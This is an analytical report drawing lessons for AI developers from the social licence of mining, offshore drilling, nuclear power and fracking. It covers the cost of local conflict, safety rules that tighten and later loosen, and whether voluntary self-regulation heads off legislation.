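Several interviewees gave the last figure, which is the fall in the project's present value for each week of delayed production. Franks and colleagues checked it against the published accounts of a Latin American mine, where a nine-month delay during construction in 2010 added $750 million to the cost, or about $19 million a week. The agreement supports the interviewees' figure but does not confirm it exactly, because theirs measures postponed income and the mine's measures extra spending.

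At $20 million a week, a year's delay costs just over $1 billion, but a long consultation costs less if it delays a mine before construction rather than after it. Suppose that a mine costs $4 billion to build, that the discount rate is 10%, and that the $20 million applies once the company has spent the money. The mine's future operating profits must then be worth about $10.9 billion. A company that waits a year before building also postpones the $4 billion, so it loses only about $660 million, or $13 million a week. Opponents also have more influence before a mine starts earning money, because its owner and the government have less reason to defend it. Among the 50 cases, the projects that companies suspended or abandoned were disproportionately in the planning and construction stages.

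If delay does not end the dispute, the company may have to redesign the project. Anglo American's Quellaveco copper project in southern Peru stalled because farmers feared losing water and other residents feared the permanent diversion of a river. After long talks, the company agreed to draw water from elsewhere and to restore the river when mining ended. The estimated cost rose from $3.3 billion to $5 billion, mainly because of the conflict, according to Franks and colleagues. The redesign was a safeguard that let the project go ahead, and the mine opened in 2022.

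Interviewees considered abandoning a project the greatest cost. The owners of the Esquel gold project in Argentina wrote off $379 million in 2006 and gave up reserves worth a projected $1.33 billion. In the Indian state of Orissa, Vedanta had already built a $1 billion refinery to process bauxite from a planned mine on a nearby hill when the government revoked the mine's environmental permits in 2010. India's Supreme Court later ruled that the mine could proceed only if the village councils in the area agreed, and all twelve refused.

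The study selected serious conflicts, so it cannot show how often mines meet them or how many of them better treatment of local people would have prevented. Some interviewees had a reason to emphasise high costs, because those costs help community-relations staff win influence inside their companies. Companies also do not necessarily respond to the costs by reducing harm. One added a 50% margin to its construction budget for delays caused by local conflict. Others took an interest during a crisis but lost it afterwards.

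### Local support and the price of gold companies

The cost figures concern projects that had gone wrong. In *Spinning Gold*, Henisz, Dorobantu and Nartey (2014) studied companies with good and bad local relations to see whether investors valued the difference. Their sample covered 1993 to 2008 and consisted of 19 Toronto-listed companies, which together owned 26 gold mines in 20 countries, not including the United States, Canada or Australia.

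The researchers and their assistants read every news report they could find about each mine. They picked out more than 50,000 occasions on which one party acted or spoke for or against another, and scored each from −10 for extreme conflict to +10 for close cooperation. About half of these events involved the mining company. The researchers measured support for the mine as a running average of the scores, with recent events counting more.

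They then compared each company's market value, M, with the value of its gold:

M = a + b(p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + …)

Here V is the value of the gold in a mine, calculated from its reserves, the cost of extraction and the gold price, and p is the chance that the mine will go ahead on schedule. The number b is the amount investors pay for each dollar of gold they can expect to reach the market, and a is a constant. If every mine is treated as certain to go ahead on schedule (p = 1), b is 0.28, so investors discount the gold by 72%. When the researchers used the support score for p, b rose to 0.52, and when they combined that score with a measure of how hard it is for a country's government to change policy, b rose to between 0.63 and 0.86. In the published version, the discount falls from 72% to between 13% and 37%.

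The fall in the discount exaggerates what the study found about local support, because multiplying V by any fraction raises b, even if the fraction contains no information. If p were 0.5 for every mine, for example, b would double to 0.56. The results therefore do not mean that winning over the neighbours would triple a company's value. The relevant test is whether a company's value rises and falls with its local support.

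Easy sites could produce this pattern even if support had no effect. A rich deposit in an empty desert may attract investors and meet little opposition. Henisz and colleagues obtained similar results when they compared each company with itself over time, which removes permanent advantages of this kind. They also found that a company's past market value did not predict its later support, so investors' enthusiasm probably wasn't causing the good relations. But some events could still affect both support and market value. The scores include the actions of government officials, so a minister's refusal to grant a permit counts as conflict and also directly reduces the mine's value.

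The study also gives no rate of return on consultation, because it measured relations and not the money spent on improving them. Yani Roditis, then chief operating officer of Gabriel Resources, told the researchers that of two otherwise identical mines, one could be worth ten times as much because it had local support. Gabriel's own planned gold mine in Romania met years of protest and never opened. The effect is much smaller for companies with many projects. Franks and colleagues cite 2012 estimates by the bank Credit Suisse that environmental, social and governance risks reduced the value of Australian mining, oil and gas shares by an average of 2.2%. An AI developer that gets nearly all its revenue from one family of models is more like the gold companies than like a large mining group.

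### Two bans and their reversals

Cobre Panamá, a huge open-pit copper mine in Panama's Atlantic rainforest, closed in November 2023 and had not reopened by December 2026. On 20 October 2023 the government gave final approval to a contract that let the Canadian company First Quantum run the mine for at least 20 more years. No accident set off the protests that followed. Protesters who feared for nature and the water supply blocked the Pan-American Highway and the mine's power plant, and small boats stopped supplies from reaching the mine's port (Martínez and Zamorano, 2023, *Panama's Supreme Court declares 20-year contract for Canadian copper mine unconstitutional*).

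The legislature responded on 3 November with Law 407, which banned new metal-mining concessions and the renewal of old ones. The protests continued. Later that month the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the contract, finding that it breached at least 25 articles of the constitution. One reason, according to Chambers' *Mining 2025* (2025), was that the state had dealt directly with the company instead of holding a public bidding process, a fault that more careful engineering would not have fixed. The court had already objected to the lack of bidding when it ruled against the mine's previous contract in 2017.

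A government-commissioned audit gave the mine a compliance score of 88% in June 2026, according to *The Cobre Panamá Mine* (Newsroom Panama, 2026). If that score also reflects how First Quantum ran the mine before 2023, the company lost the mine despite meeting most of its environmental, legal and operating obligations. *Panama panel backs path to Cobre Panama restart* (Jamasmie, 2026) reports that a ministerial committee has since advised negotiating a restart so that income from the mine can pay for closing it properly. President José Raúl Mulino announced talks in November and said that any agreement would not be a concession. But *Cobre Panamá* (Gordón Guerrel, 2026) reports that the government has yet to settle on a legal basis for operating the mine, and that closing it would take two decades. The first official meeting took place on 23 November, and the government promised to hear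 the public before deciding.

The people who closed the mine may not have lived near it. Newsroom Panama's *Donoso Residents of Panama Demand Participation in Mining Debate* (2026) quotes Abel Olivero, a resident who speaks for communities near the site. He complains that in 2023 "other groups managed to impose their criteria" and argues that the mine can bring benefits. Olivero spoke after a meeting organised by a civic group with links to mining, so he may not represent everyone nearby. Still, a company could lose a mine to a national protest even if it had won over every nearby village.

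Copper stays in the ground when a mine shuts, so the closure has postponed First Quantum's profits rather than destroyed them. At a 10% discount rate, a three-year postponement costs about a quarter of the mine's remaining value, not counting site maintenance.

In March 2017, El Salvador's legislature made the country the first to ban all metal mining. No large metal mine was operating there at the time. Opponents feared for the country's scarce clean water, and an old gold mine near San Sebastián had already polluted a river with acid and metals. The Canadian company Pacific Rim had applied to mine gold in the department of Cabañas, failed to get a permit and sued the state for about $250 million. An arbitration tribunal ruled against the company in October 2016.

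President Nayib Bukele called the ban absurd, and the legislature, where he had a large majority, repealed it in December 2024. Mining remained legal in 2026, but many people still opposed it. Diario Co Latino's *Comunidades exigen prohibición de la minería en el Día Mundial* (2026) reported that communities in Cabañas and two other departments demanded a new ban in July. In August the same paper's *Iglesia católica reitera llamado a las autoridades a frenar la minería* (2026) reported that the Catholic Church had repeated its call to scrap the new mining law. By December a member of the legislature, Reynaldo Cardoza, also favoured scrapping it. Diario Co Latino's *Yo no voté a favor de la minería; mi partido votó* (2026) quotes him as saying that his party had voted for mining but he had not. The industry has still not regained acceptance, and a company considering a mine that will take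 decades to repay its cost has to allow for the possibility that a later legislature will restore the ban.

### Why offshore drilling resumed within months

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. In late May the US government halted new deepwater drilling. It lifted the halt on 12 October, and at the end of February 2011, about nine months after drilling ceased, it approved the first new well of the kind it had stopped. Wells already producing oil kept running throughout. Companies faced stricter safety rules afterwards but went on to produce more oil from the Gulf than before the accident. The physical harm was far worse than any caused by Cobre Panamá before it closed.

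Dependence on the product explains part of the difference. Americans needed oil, and the Gulf supplied more than a quarter of the country's crude. Drivers could not switch to another fuel within a year. Panama, by contrast, exported its copper, so ordinary Panamanians lost nothing as consumers when the mine shut. The mine produced about 1.5% of the world's supply, and foreign buyers could turn to other mines.

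Panama did lose income when the mine closed. IMF (2025) estimates that the mine directly and indirectly provided about 5% of the country's economic output and 2% of its jobs, and that the closure was the main reason growth fell from 7.3% in 2023 to 2.9% in 2024. The government lost much less, with the lost public revenue worth about 0.6% of output, according to an IMF estimate reported in Madry's *Panama GDP growth expected to slow in 2024*. Harm to other industries also seems to have been limited, according to IMF's *Panama* (2025). Most Panamanians could oppose the mine without expecting to lose their own jobs. Voters in El Salvador had even less income to lose from a ban, because there was no large mine to close.

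In Louisiana, the people whose coast the oil had polluted often worked in the oil industry or sold things to people who did. The state's Republican governor and its Democratic senator both fought the drilling halt. An earlier spill off California suggests how much this local income matters. In 1969 a well near Santa Barbara released roughly 100,000 barrels, a small fraction of the later Gulf spill, and California has granted no new drilling leases in its own waters since. Californians needed petrol as much as Louisianans did, so dependence on oil cannot explain why the Gulf halt lasted months and California's has lasted more than half a century. The Santa Barbara coast earned less from drilling and had more to lose from ugly platforms and dirty beaches.

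Legal differences matter too. The Gulf halt was a temporary order with an end date, meant to give officials time to write better rules, while Panama's court removed the mine's legal basis in a ruling with no end date. The Gulf order was probably temporary partly because the United States needed the oil, and four cases are too few to separate the effect of a restriction's legal form from the effect of the economic interests behind it. The cases are still evidence against the assumption that the worst accidents bring the longest bans.

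### Data centres and AI models

A data centre resembles a mine in that it occupies a fixed site, has identifiable neighbours, and requires its owner to spend most of the money before it earns anything. Residents can challenge its permits, and they have most influence before construction. An AI company can therefore do what the pulp mills did and ask residents what bothers them before it designs the building. Local income also matters, because a finished data centre employs few people compared with an oilfield, so its neighbours may have as little reason to defend it as most Panamanians had to defend the mine.

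An AI model has no neighbours and no site that opponents could blockade with small boats. They have to work through lawmakers, courts or customers, which is slower but can affect a whole country at once. No local group can settle the matter by agreeing to it, as the twelve Indian village councils could. A developer can consult the staff and patients of a hospital that plans to use its model, but people who fear losing their jobs to the model, or fear an attack that somebody else plans with it, live everywhere. Social licence for the model itself is therefore closer to ordinary national politics than to an agreement with a community.

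AI users, like drivers, benefit directly from the product. If they come to depend on it at work, they will probably resist a long industry-wide halt. Their resistance would protect an individual developer much less, because lawmakers can restrict one company with little harm to users as long as rivals offer similar models. The world's copper buyers could likewise manage without Cobre Panamá.

First Quantum's copper will be just as good after three years underground, but a three-year-old AI model would be far behind its competitors. A restriction of the same length could therefore cost an AI developer a larger share of its product's value, which strengthens the case for preventing one. For the same reason, a safeguard that delays a launch is also more expensive for an AI developer, particularly if rivals do not wait.

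## When a safety rule later stops the industry

Five European governments blocked new genetically modified crops by using an approval system designed to check their safety. A safeguard can become a restriction in other ways. Regulators may add requirements after each incident until the product costs too much, a numerical limit may make harmless events count as public violations, or a rule may require the cooperation of someone who then refuses.

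### Nuclear rules before and after Three Mile Island

A regulatory ratchet is the tendency of safety rules to tighten after incidents and rarely loosen afterwards. American nuclear power is the usual example, though its rules were tightening well before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In 1971 a federal court ordered regulators to examine each plant's environmental effects more thoroughly, which held up licences for more than a year. In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that burned the cables of several safety systems. The Cato Institute's *Would carbon tax rejuvenate nuclear energy* cites this fire as evidence that experience justified at least some of the stricter rules. It adds that in the worst cases builders had to redo finished work because standards had changed during construction.

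On 28 March 1979 a stuck valve and operators' mistakes caused part of a reactor core to melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no health effects among people nearby. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. It then required changes to control rooms, operator training and emergency plans, including at plants already under construction.

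One American rule can become more demanding without any accident. Besides setting maximum doses of radiation, it requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that it is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. An operator should then take a precaution whenever

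cost of precaution < v × dose avoided

where v is the value of avoiding one unit of dose. If very small doses were harmless, v would fall to zero at some point and the operator could stop. Under the linear model it never does, so each improvement in equipment can create a new duty.

But the word "reasonably" limits how much an operator must spend. In 1975 the commission set that limit at $1,000 per person-rem avoided for the radioactive material that reactors discharge. A person-rem is one rem of radiation received by one person. A $50,000 filter that spared 10,000 neighbours a thousandth of a rem each would avoid 10 person-rem at $5,000 each, so the operator could leave it out.

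### How much of the cost came from safety

Evaluating AI Impacts' claim that safety oversight raised American nuclear construction costs tenfold requires a breakdown of those costs, which *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) provides. The paper compares 107 plants by overnight cost, which excludes interest. Costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. In the learning formula given earlier, this makes b about −1.1, whereas b is positive for a technology that gets cheaper. Repeating a design did not lower costs either. For three of the four most common standard designs, the first plant was the cheapest, and for the fourth it was among the cheapest.

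Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs accounted for 72% of the rise in the cost of one widely used reactor design. These costs cover engineering, supervision, temporary site buildings and similar support, but not the plant itself. According to a 1988 US Department of Energy database, the reasons mostly had to do with safety rules. The rules multiplied quickly, designers kept changing their plans to comply, crews redid work, and managers became preoccupied with inspections. The database did not measure how much each of these problems cost.

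Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to measure why the cost of one part of the plant rose: the containment building, which keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident. The cost of its materials and labour more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The researchers attribute about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspections that slowed the work, and about 30% to research and redesign. Most of the rest came from a decline in workers' performance that no safety rule directly required. In a survey at six plants, workers blamed 27% of their unproductive time on missing materials and tools.

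These shares allow a rough check on the tenfold claim. If the cost of a plant rose from 1 to 10 and the shares for the containment building applied to the whole plant, the cost would still have risen to 7.3 without the direct interference. If all the redesign also counted as safety, the cost would have risen to 4.6 without the interference and the redesign. The effect of safety rules could be larger, because they may have contributed to the poor morale and the waiting. It could also be smaller, because most of a plant is less critical to safety than the containment building, whose materials and labour made up only 3–4% of the total cost. The study therefore supports the view that safety rules were a major cause of the increase, but not that they explain all of it.

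The Cato Institute considers it unresolved whether the nuclear safety rules were worth their cost. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, and studies of construction costs don't account for accidents the rules may have prevented.

### Orders collapsed before the accident

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978. They eventually cancelled every order made after 1973. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island therefore cannot have caused the collapse in orders, although it may have prevented a recovery.

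Slower growth in demand explains much of it. Americans' use of electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, but after the oil crisis of 1973 the rate fell to about 3%. A utility that had expected demand to double in ten years could now expect it to rise by only a third, and needed far fewer new plants of any kind.

Interest rates also rose steeply, which especially hurts plants that take many years to build. If a builder borrows evenly over n years at an interest rate r, the final bill is (e^(rn) − 1)/(rn) times the overnight cost. The table shows how much interest adds for some example values.

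| Construction time | Interest rate of 7% | Interest rate of 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 24% | 46% |
| 12 years | 57% | 124% |

The higher interest rate alone adds 22 percentage points and the longer construction time alone adds 33, but together they add 100, so nobody can neatly divide the damage between regulation and economics. A delay costs much more when interest rates are high, whether regulators or bad management caused it.

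Poor management has continued to raise costs under steadier rules. The commission licensed both construction and operation of two recent projects, Vogtle in Georgia and VC Summer in South Carolina, before the main work began. Crews at both sites still laid concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's estimating guidelines assumed. The owners of VC Summer abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. By 2020 the estimated cost of Vogtle had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion, and the final cost was even higher.

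### The American reforms of 2024 to 2026

The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license reactors more efficiently and lowered fees for some applicants. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 called for licensing decisions within 18 months and a revision of all the commission's regulations.

By mid-November 2026 the commission had completed some of the narrower changes. The first major reactor rule it completed under the order lets companies support their applications with test data from government demonstration reactors, though they must still meet the commission's safety requirements, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Newsroom America also reports that a rule of 30 October is meant to settle most contested licence hearings in about a year. In November the commission limited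 its independent safety committee's reviews to new kinds of reactor and other matters important to safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

The broader changes have taken longer. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from July. In September, the commission proposed a wider revision that would also cover existing plants.

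The commission also wants to drop ALARA but keep the maximum doses. Operators would instead have to take stronger precautions as doses approached the limits, according to McDermott (2026) in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*. The Energy Department has already abandoned ALARA, and the commission was still preparing to do so in late August, according to Brumfiel (2026) in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters he expected no major changes at existing large plants but said companies designing smaller reactors could move faster. If he is right, ALARA was not the main burden on existing plants.

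So safety rules can be loosened, but Congress didn't pass the ADVANCE Act until 45 years after Three Mile Island. At a 10% discount rate, a dollar of profit that arrives 45 years late is worth about one cent. McDermott links the reforms to surging demand for electricity, partly from AI data centres. As with oil drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, politicians became more eager to relax a restriction when people needed the product.

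### Britain's earthquake limit for shale gas

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, means pumping fluid underground at high pressure to crack rock and release the gas inside. In spring 2011 the company Cuadrilla set off more than 50 tremors near Preese Hall in Lancashire. Drill or Drop's *What does a red light mean for fracking* (2018) puts the largest at magnitude 2.3, which people across the area could feel. The tremors also bent the well's steel lining, according to Friends of the Earth's *Fracking and earthquakes*.

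The government responded in 2012 with a "traffic light" system. A tremor of magnitude 0.5 or more triggered the red light, which required a company to stop pumping, reduce the pressure, check the well and wait 18 hours. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so a tremor of 0.5 moves the ground about 60 times less than one of 2.3, and people rarely feel it.

Cuadrilla began fracking at a new site, Preston New Road, in October 2018 and triggered its first red light within two weeks. The tremor had a magnitude of 0.8, too small to be felt at the surface, according to Drill or Drop's *The shadow of Preese Hall over UK fracking regulations* (2018). Seven tremors exceeded the limit that year, three during fracking and four afterwards, according to Drill or Drop's *Fracking tremor limit could be raised safely say scientists* (2019). People nearby felt two of them.

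Tremors often breach a low limit because small tremors are much more common than large ones. In *Red-light thresholds for induced seismicity in the UK*, Schultz, Baptie and colleagues (2023) use a standard relationship in which the number of tremors above magnitude M is proportional to 10^(−bM), with b about 1.05. Tremors therefore exceed magnitude 0.5 about 18 times as often as they exceed 1.7, roughly the limit that Schultz and colleagues calculate for Preston New Road.

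Ministers had presented the limit of magnitude 0.5 as a cautious starting point that they might raise with experience. Cuadrilla asked for a higher limit, pointing to limits of 4 in Canada and 2.7 in California. Brian Baptie, a seismologist at the British Geological Survey, called the British rules "quite conservative" in The Independent's *Safe to raise limits for seismic tremors at UK fracking sites*. But the energy minister, Claire Perry, refused to change the limit, and campaigners threatened to go to court if the government gave way to the industry. In Drill or Drop's *UK fracking tremor rules absurd and unworkable says Ineos* (2019), campaigners dismissed a similar demand from the chemicals company Ineos as the act of a desperate industry. The tremors that breached the limit made it harder to relax, even though they had done no damage.

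The tremor that ended fracking struck near Cuadrilla's second well at the site on 26 August 2019. It had a magnitude of 2.9, and the regulator suspended operations. Residents sent in 2,266 reports of shaking, and nearly 150 reported light damage such as cracks, though no expert checked those claims. In November the government imposed a moratorium on fracking in England. In a statement reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament (2019), the minister said the regulations had worked effectively until then.

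### Whether a looser limit would have saved the industry

Schultz and colleagues calculated where a limit based on harm would have been set. They estimated how much shaking and damage British people had tolerated in earlier tremors. Since stronger tremors can follow after pumping stops, they then calculated the magnitude at which a company should abandon a well to have an even chance of staying within that tolerance. That magnitude ranges from 1.2 near large cities to 2.5 where few people live.

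A fixed limit of 1.7 would have spared Cuadrilla some pauses in 2018, but it would not have prevented the August 2019 tremor that led to the moratorium. The strongest tremor during the first six stages of fracking at the second well was 1.6, just below that limit. The 2.9 tremor came more than three days after the seventh stage had finished, when there was no pumping left to stop.

A limit that changed with new evidence might have prevented it. Only 48% of the tremors in the first six stages happened during pumping, compared with the usual figure of about 86%, so a larger tremor after pumping was more likely than usual. The researchers found that if the limit had been lowered to reflect this, the 1.6 tremor on 21 August would have ended work at the well before the stage that produced the 2.9 tremor. The same method would not have stopped work at the first well. An adjustable limit might therefore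 have closed one well sooner and given the industry a chance to continue elsewhere.

The researchers acknowledge that these results benefit from hindsight. They also estimated what the public would tolerate partly from the reaction to the same tremors. That reaction may have depended on the official limit, since people who have heard that work must stop at 0.5 may find 1.6 alarming. Britons had lived for decades with coal-mining tremors of up to 3.1, but surveys show they are less tolerant of tremors from fracking.

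The industry also faced planning delays and legal challenges, which BBC's *Labour plans new law to ban fracking permanently* lists alongside the earthquakes. The low limit slowed fracking and gave opponents publicity, but the evidence does not show that the industry would have succeeded without it.

The moratorium has been in place for seven years, except for a few weeks in 2022. Liz Truss's government decided to lift it (Keating, *Government moves to lift fracking ban in England*), but the next prime minister, Rishi Sunak, reversed that decision. The moratorium is government policy, not law, as Friends of the Earth complains, so a future government could easily end it.

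The current government plans to stop issuing new onshore licences in England and to keep the moratorium for existing ones (Drill or Drop, *Government ban on new onshore oil and gas licences*, 2025). A minister has confirmed that the Energy Independence Bill will end new licences (Parallel Parliament, *Fracking*, 2026). The bill entered Parliament on 4 November 2026 (UK Parliament, *Energy Independence Bill*, 2026), and its second reading began in early December. But the government will not ban fracking that uses smaller volumes of fluid (Drill or Drop, *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking*, 2026). Northern Ireland's Assembly went further, voting on 30 November to end licences for all onshore oil and gas (4ni, *Assembly Backs Onshore Oil And Gas Bill*, 2026).

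### Shoreham and the power to refuse

After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required an emergency plan for everyone within about ten miles of a reactor. These plans normally depend on local officials to direct traffic and order evacuations. The Long Island Lighting Company had nearly finished its Shoreham plant in New York State when Suffolk County refused in February 1983 to take part. The county had concluded that a safe evacuation was impossible, and the roads off Long Island all lead through New York City. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the refusal. The company proposed using its own employees, but courts ruled that the employees had no legal power to direct an evacuation.

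The county could delay Shoreham but could not veto it outright. In 1987 the commission changed its rules so that it could assume local officials would help in a real emergency. In April 1989 it licensed the plant to run at full power. By then the company had agreed to transfer Shoreham to a state authority for one dollar, in return for higher electricity prices that would recover most of the plant's cost of about $5.5 billion. The plant ran only in low-power tests and never operated commercially.

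A similar refusal did not stop the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. Part of Massachusetts lies within ten miles of Seabrook, and the state's governor would not take part in emergency planning. The commission licensed the plant in 1990 anyway, and the plant still produces electricity. The emergency rule gave opponents time and bargaining power in both cases, but New Hampshire's government supported Seabrook, while New York's opposed Shoreham and controlled the prices its owner could charge.

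Shoreham was in financial trouble before the county refused. Its estimated cost had grown from about $75 million in the 1960s to roughly $2 billion by the late 1970s, and in 1983 a crankshaft broke in one of its emergency generators. Still, if the owner of a finished $5 billion plant could earn 10% elsewhere, it forgoes about $500 million for every year the plant stands idle. As with mines, local objections are far cheaper to settle before construction.

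A voluntary safeguard can also give opponents a forum for their objections. Harvard researchers planned a geoengineering experiment, SCoPEx, to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a high-altitude balloon and study how it behaved. Harvard appointed an independent committee to advise on the project. The team first wanted to test the balloon over Sweden in 2021 without releasing any dust. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, objected. The committee then advised Harvard to suspend the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without flying the balloon.

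The SCoPEx flight would probably have failed even without a committee, although it seems to be a stronger example of a safeguard stopping a project because no accident or shortage of customers stopped it. The committee did not create the opposition, and the Swedish company that was to launch the balloon also withdrew. AI Impacts suspects that small groups can stop such experiments partly because the public distrusts attempts to manipulate the environment.

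### Rules that can loosen as well as tighten

Removing the safeguard might not have saved American nuclear power, British shale gas or the Shoreham nuclear plant. But each would have had a better chance under rules that based limits on harm, scheduled reviews and set out in advance how work could resume.

A limit based on harm can be combined with an earlier warning. Schultz and colleagues argue that the British limit of magnitude 0.5 was really a warning level, because it led only to a pause. For Preese Hall they calculate a stopping point of about 1.7, and they suggest a warning level two units lower, at −0.3, would be enough. Engineers would have to respond to smaller tremors than under the old rule, but without a public halt each time. AI companies that publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities face the same choice.

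Setting a date for review in advance makes it easier to relax a rule without appearing to give in to the industry. British ministers had said they might raise the tremor limit, but they set no date for deciding. By the time Cuadrilla asked for an increase, it had broken the limit several times, so granting one would have looked like a favour. A scheduled review could also have tightened the rule, which the evidence from the second well would have justified. The review would have had to take place between stages of fracking, because an annual one would have come too late.

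Rules for restarting work after a safety stop help only if they cover serious events as well as minor ones. The 18-hour pause worked well for small tremors, and Cuadrilla resumed fracking after each one in 2018. PreventionWeb's *Fracking causes earthquakes by design* pointed out that nobody had decided what magnitude should close a site permanently, or whether a site could keep stopping and restarting indefinitely. After the magnitude 2.9 tremor, the government said it would keep the moratorium until new evidence showed that fracking was safe. Companies could not easily collect that evidence without fracking. An agreed test at a remote site, with a low magnitude limit for stopping work, would have let them do so.

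When a rule depends on local cooperation, regulators can seek that cooperation before construction and decide then what happens if someone refuses. The commission's newer licences, which cover both construction and operation, require it to settle emergency plans before the main building work starts. A community may still refuse, but at that stage the company loses a site rather than a finished power plant.

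## Whether early restraint heads off legislation

People campaign for a law when they expect to get more from it than companies will give them voluntarily. Companies can therefore sometimes avoid a law by providing part of what it would have required, which economists call pre-emption by self-regulation. (In American AI policy, pre-emption usually means something else, that a federal law overrides state laws.)

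### Doing just enough

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model pre-emption in three steps. Companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to organise for a law, which takes time and money. If they don't, there is no law. If they do, both sides lobby, and the government requires a cut whose size depends on how hard each side lobbies.

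Let v be the voluntary cut, m the total cut that a law would require, B the value citizens place on a cut of a given size, and F what it costs them to organise and lobby. Citizens leave the companies alone if

B(v) ≥ B(m) − F

Companies choose the smallest cut, v, that meets this condition, because a smaller one would not prevent the law and a larger one would cost more than necessary. Suppose a law would cut pollution by 10 tonnes, and removing each tonne is worth $10 million to citizens and costs companies $6 million.

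| Cost of organising | Voluntary cut | Citizens' gain | Companies' cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 tonnes | $100 million | $60 million |
| $30 million | 7 tonnes | $70 million | $42 million |
| $60 million | 4 tonnes | $40 million | $24 million |
| $120 million | None | None | None |

Companies do the most when citizens can organise easily. In the last row, getting a law passed would take more effort than the law is worth to citizens, so companies face no threat and do nothing.

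The voluntary cut can leave everyone at least as well off as the law would. If organising costs citizens $30 million, a law worth $100 million to them leaves a net gain of $70 million, the same as they get from the voluntary cut. Companies pay $42 million instead of $60 million and also save the cost of lobbying. If they cut slightly more than 7 tonnes, both sides are better off than under the law.

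Citizens can still lose if a voluntary step weakens the law they could get later. Suppose that after a voluntary cut of 4 tonnes, lawmakers would see the problem as nearly solved and require only 3 more. Organising would then bring citizens $30 million and cost them $30 million, so they would have no reason to do it. They would end up with $40 million instead of the $70 million they could have had if the companies had done nothing at first. Maxwell and colleagues therefore claim that everyone benefits only under certain conditions.

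A company that does just enough to prevent a law also has no protection against a sudden change in opinion. If an accident raised the value citizens place on each tonne cut to $15 million, a law would be worth $120 million to them after the cost of organising, and the company's 7-tonne cut only $105 million. They would then organise, unless the company had already cut 8 tonnes. Activists may also keep up the pressure. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, models companies that regulate themselves to prevent a law and activists who start and continue boycotts to make one more likely.

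Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals in US states. They used membership of conservation groups as a sign of how easily a state's citizens could organise. Between 1988 and 1992, releases fell faster in states with more members, as the theory predicts. But those states may also have had stricter inspectors, or customers who avoided polluters. The result also suggests only that companies pollute less when they expect a law. It leaves untested the other half of the theory, that their restraint stops laws from being passed.

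### How voluntary steps change support for a law

In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, government officials and activists about voluntary environmental programmes and measured their support for stricter government rules. They reached the activists with help from the bird conservation group Audubon. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much tougher laws. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

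The result for officials and activists matters more than the result for voters, because officials write the rules and, in Maxwell and colleagues' model, activists do most of the organising. But the participants were reacting only to a description of a programme, and in a real dispute they would also hear opponents' criticisms of it.

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that people could become more willing to support a law requiring a change, such as a switch to eggs from cage-free hens, after learning that a company had made it. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls the research contradictory on whether corporate action of this kind reduces support for regulation.

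The number of companies taking part may explain much of the contradiction. A law seems to add little if every company has already acted, but the case for one is stronger if a single company has shown that the change is affordable and its rivals still haven't made it. A single AI developer that adopts costly safeguards may therefore make a law more likely. That isn't necessarily bad for the developer, since the law would make its rivals pay for the same safeguards.

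The credibility of voluntary measures also affects whether they head off legislation. In November 2020, Switzerland held a referendum on making Swiss companies liable for harm to people and the environment abroad. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020) reports a survey of 1,564 Swiss residents on the issue. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Hearing about self-regulation lowered support, but substantially so only when the voluntary scheme was credible. With support at 60%, opponents of a law need to change the minds of a tenth of all voters to defeat it. In the referendum, 50.7% voted for the proposal, and it failed only because most cantons rejected it. The business campaign against it also made many other arguments, so the defeat can't be attributed to promises of self-regulation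 alone.

Companies seem to face only a small penalty for making empty promises. Kolcava's *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* found that accusations of false environmental claims changed what people thought of a company but only modestly changed the policies they wanted. However, a promise that nobody believes also does little to protect a company from regulation.

Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on the commitments of AI companies. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) came closest in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, where they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Proposals that put safety before innovation had a 12-point advantage. Government control had only about a quarter of that advantage over self-regulation by technology companies. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred government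 control, Brazilians slightly preferred the companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, participants overall had no preference between the two.

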